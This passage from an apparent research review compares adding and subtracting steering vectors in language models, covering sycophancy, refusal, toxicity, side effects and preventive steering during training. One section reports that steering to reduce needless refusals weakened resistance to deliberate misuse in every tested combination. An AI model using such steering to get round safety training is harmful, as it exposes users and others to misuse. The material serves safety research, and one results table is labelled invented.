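Sycophancy responded to both suppression and promotion. Refusal responded only to suppression, and hallucination increased under both, perhaps because any disturbance makes a model more likely to invent things. Suppression moved sycophancy about twice as far as promotion did. Sycophancy started near the middle of the scale, so floor and ceiling effects are a less likely explanation here. But Raj chose the strengths for suppression and promotion separately, so they could differ.

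### What steering damages

Promotion and suppression can both damage abilities they weren't meant to change. With the 3-point limit, Raj found that perplexity on encyclopedia text rose by an average of 6.6% and accuracy on school mathematics fell by an average of 10.2 percentage points. These averages combine promotion and suppression, and the limit did not cover either test. The mathematics test had only 64 questions, and in 42 of the 56 settings the drop could have been due to chance. Perplexity rose more when the steering was stronger relative to the activations.

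Hao and colleagues report that perplexity got worse on almost all topics at a steering strength of 1. They measured how well the steered model predicted answers that the unsteered model had written. No model can predict those answers better on average than the unsteered model itself, so nearly any change would make the predictions worse. The result therefore shows that steering changed the model, but the change may include the intended effect as well as damage.

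Their test of general knowledge is easier to interpret. At a strength of 2, vectors from a single pair of examples lowered the smaller model's score by 31% and the larger model's by 60%. With 89 examples, the smaller model's score rose by 4% and the larger model's fell by 8%. More examples probably average out irrelevant features that would otherwise do additional damage. Both side-effect tests used positive strengths, so they don't show what side effects subtraction would have had.

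Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, measured the effects of positive and negative steering on 13 models as they wrote summaries. The table gives their results for the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 on news articles. A higher score means more of the property, except for the reading score, where a lower score means simpler language. Positive steering was meant to make the language simpler.

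| | Strength −2 | Strength −1 | No steering | Strength 1 | Strength 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus on a topic | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Positive sentiment | −0.55 | −0.30 | −0.08 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| Reading score | 6.69 | 6.52 | 6.00 | 4.94 | 5.40 |
| Toxicity | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

At a steering strength of 2, promotion and suppression changed topic focus by almost the same amount, but promotion changed sentiment nearly twice as much. Suppressing toxicity had no measurable effect because the summaries weren't toxic to begin with.

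In all the models, strengths beyond 2 in either direction substantially lowered the quality of the text. The models first invented facts that suited the steering, such as happy events for positive sentiment, and then repeated related words. Promoting toxicity lowered quality the most, with a sharp drop beyond a strength of 1. Braun and colleagues attribute this to the models' safety training. If so, promoting an ordinary behaviour may lower quality much less.

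In one version, a gate turned off the vector whenever the activation already pointed further toward the wanted property than the average positive example did. This improved the text but made the property weaker in it. The gate acts on promotion, so the tradeoff isn't limited to gated removal.

Suppression can also remove useful behavior. In *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026), subtracting a feature for checking an answer from several perspectives reduced such checks from 13 to 9 per response. Accuracy on a set of 30 competition problems fell from 46.7% to 43.3%, a difference of one problem that could easily be due to chance. The experiment subtracted the feature at every step, whether or not a check would have helped.

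### Adding a trait during training to prevent it

Promotion can also keep a trait out of a model. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes vectors for traits such as evil, sycophancy and hallucination in two open models. The researchers trained the models on datasets that caused these traits. One contained only wrong answers to mathematics problems, yet training on it made the models show all three traits in other contexts.

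Subtracting the trait's vector after training reversed the change in the model's character but could lower its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Adding the vector during training and removing it afterwards largely prevented the model from acquiring the trait, with little or no loss on the test.

Adding the trait works because training changes a model only as far as it needs to fit the data. Let m be how far the model's own activations point toward the trait, a the amount that steering adds, and t the amount that best fits the training data. In a simplified case, training minimises

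½(m + a − t)²

and so moves m toward t − a. Suppose m starts at 0 and t is 3. The table gives the results of different steering.

| Steering | Trait the model learns | Trait in use |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 |
| Subtract 3 after training | 3 | 0 |
| Add 2 during training | 1 | 1 |
| Add 3 during training | 0 | 0 |
| Subtract 3 during training | 6 | 6 |

If steering during training already supplies the 3 units of the trait needed to fit the data, training doesn't push the model to produce them itself, so the model lacks the trait once the vector is removed. Subtracting the vector during training would instead make the model learn an even stronger trait to compensate. Real training may not follow this arithmetic exactly, because the model could still learn the trait in ways that a single vector doesn't cover.

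Subtraction and preventive steering act at different times, so the lesser damage from preventive steering doesn't show that promotion is less harmful than suppression. Subtraction changes the activations whenever someone uses the model. Preventive steering adds the vector only during training, so the model later runs unsteered and avoids this source of damage. A fair test of whether adding or subtracting the vector does less damage would apply both at the same stage.

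### When reducing refusals weakens safeguards

A steering method can pass ordinary tests for side effects and still make a model easier to misuse. Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, studied needless refusals, as when a model won't explain how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They distinguish three things that steering should leave intact:

- general abilities, such as fluency, knowledge and mathematics
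- closely related behaviour, in this case refusing harmful requests
- the same related behaviour when someone deliberately tries to get around the model's safety training

In tests of five steering methods on four models with up to 8 billion parameters, the models answered more harmless questions that they had previously refused. They mostly kept their general abilities, though one method seriously damaged one model, and they usually still refused openly harmful requests. But resistance to deliberate attempts at misuse fell in all 20 combinations of model and method, even though every method included some protection for justified refusals.

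Four of the methods added a vector toward answering, and the fifth removed a direction associated with needless refusals, so the loss wasn't specific to addition or removal. But all five had the same aim, so the experiment doesn't show whether promoting refusal would have an equally hidden downside, perhaps more needless refusals on unusual prompts.

The study shows that comparing suppression with promotion requires testing both the intended effect and the side effects on new kinds of prompts, not just familiar ones.

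### Why inducing and removing can need different directions

Adding a direction tests whether it is sufficient for a behaviour, and removing it tests whether it is necessary. Suppose a model has two signals that affect whether it refuses. The table shows the effect of steering only the first.

| | Either signal is enough | Both signals are required |
|---|---|---|
| Add the first when neither is present | Refuses | Doesn't refuse |
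| Remove the first when both are present | Still refuses | Stops refusing |

In the first case, promotion needs one direction and suppression needs two, while in the second the reverse is true. An experiment that uses a single direction for both could therefore find either promotion or suppression more effective, depending only on how the model combines its signals.

*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* found that the number of directions needed depends on the kind of refusal.

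The difference between adding and removing a direction can be larger on new prompts. If the prompts used to build a vector activate only the first signal, removing its direction will look fully effective but fail on new prompts that activate the second. Adding the first direction may still work on those prompts, because its effect doesn't depend on which signal they normally activate. Promotion could therefore generalize better than removal where either signal is enough to produce the behavior, though removing more directions might close the gap.

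### A fair comparison

A comparison of promotion and suppression should add and subtract the same direction at the same layer. Feng and colleagues found an advantage for promotion, but they did not compare the two this way. The behaviour should also be one that can simply be absent, such as mentioning Paris when recommending places to visit, rather than one of two possible answers. The experimenters could choose prompts on which the unsteered model mentions Paris about half the time, which leaves equal room for promotion and suppression.

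The experimenters would then have to match the size of the effects. Gated removal has no strength to adjust, so they could match the other methods to it. Suppose it lowers the log-odds of mentioning Paris by 1 on a set of calibration prompts. They would then choose the strength of subtraction that also lowers the log-odds by 1, and the strength of addition that raises them by 1. If the model mentioned Paris 50% of the time without steering, it would do so 27% of the time with removal or subtraction and 73% of the time with addition. Ungated projection removal might have a larger effect, but they could reduce it to the same size by deleting only part of the component along the direction.

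The comparison also needs a gated form of promotion to separate the effect of the sign from that of the gate. The experimenters would keep all strengths fixed and measure how much of each shift remained on new prompts. The results below are invented.

| Operation | Shift on calibration prompts | Shift on new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Gated addition | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Subtraction | −1.0 | −0.6 |
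| Gated removal | −1.0 | −0.9 |

The full table would show that, without a gate, suppression generalizes no better than promotion, and that a gate helps suppression more than it helps promotion. Comparing only addition with gated removal would instead suggest that suppression generalizes much better.

In some of the new prompts, users should push against the steering by asking for Paris during suppression and asking the model to leave it out during promotion. Tests for side effects should use the same matched strengths and cover prompts where Paris is irrelevant, general abilities, and related behaviours such as mentioning France. The tests of related behaviours could follow the matrix in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*.

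In its scoring, *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) separates neutral answers from answers that show the opposite behaviour, because successful suppression may produce either. It also warns that a judge can mistake nonsense for the target behaviour, for example by scoring it as hallucination. The paper therefore accepts a steering strength only if more than 28 of 32 responses are at least somewhat fluent.

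Existing studies contain many of these parts, but none has all of them.

| Study | Useful parts | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | Both signs, logits, changed instructions | One slope for both signs |
| Hao and colleagues | Both signs, new kinds of questions | Perplexity and knowledge tested only under addition |
| Braun and colleagues | Separate results for each sign, text quality | Equal strengths instead of equal shifts, no removal |
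| Subbiah and colleagues | Many styles, new tasks | No suppression |
| Yang and colleagues | Many methods, new languages, many side effects | Almost no suppression |
| Goyal and Daumé | Addition and removal, deliberate misuse | Only one aim, to reduce refusals |
| Raj | Same vector for both signs, new questions, side effects | No matched shifts, no removal |

Raj's experiment would need the fewest changes because it already fixes the vector and strength before testing. The changes would be to choose each strength to produce the same shift in log-odds, add gated and ungated removal, and report side effects separately for each operation.
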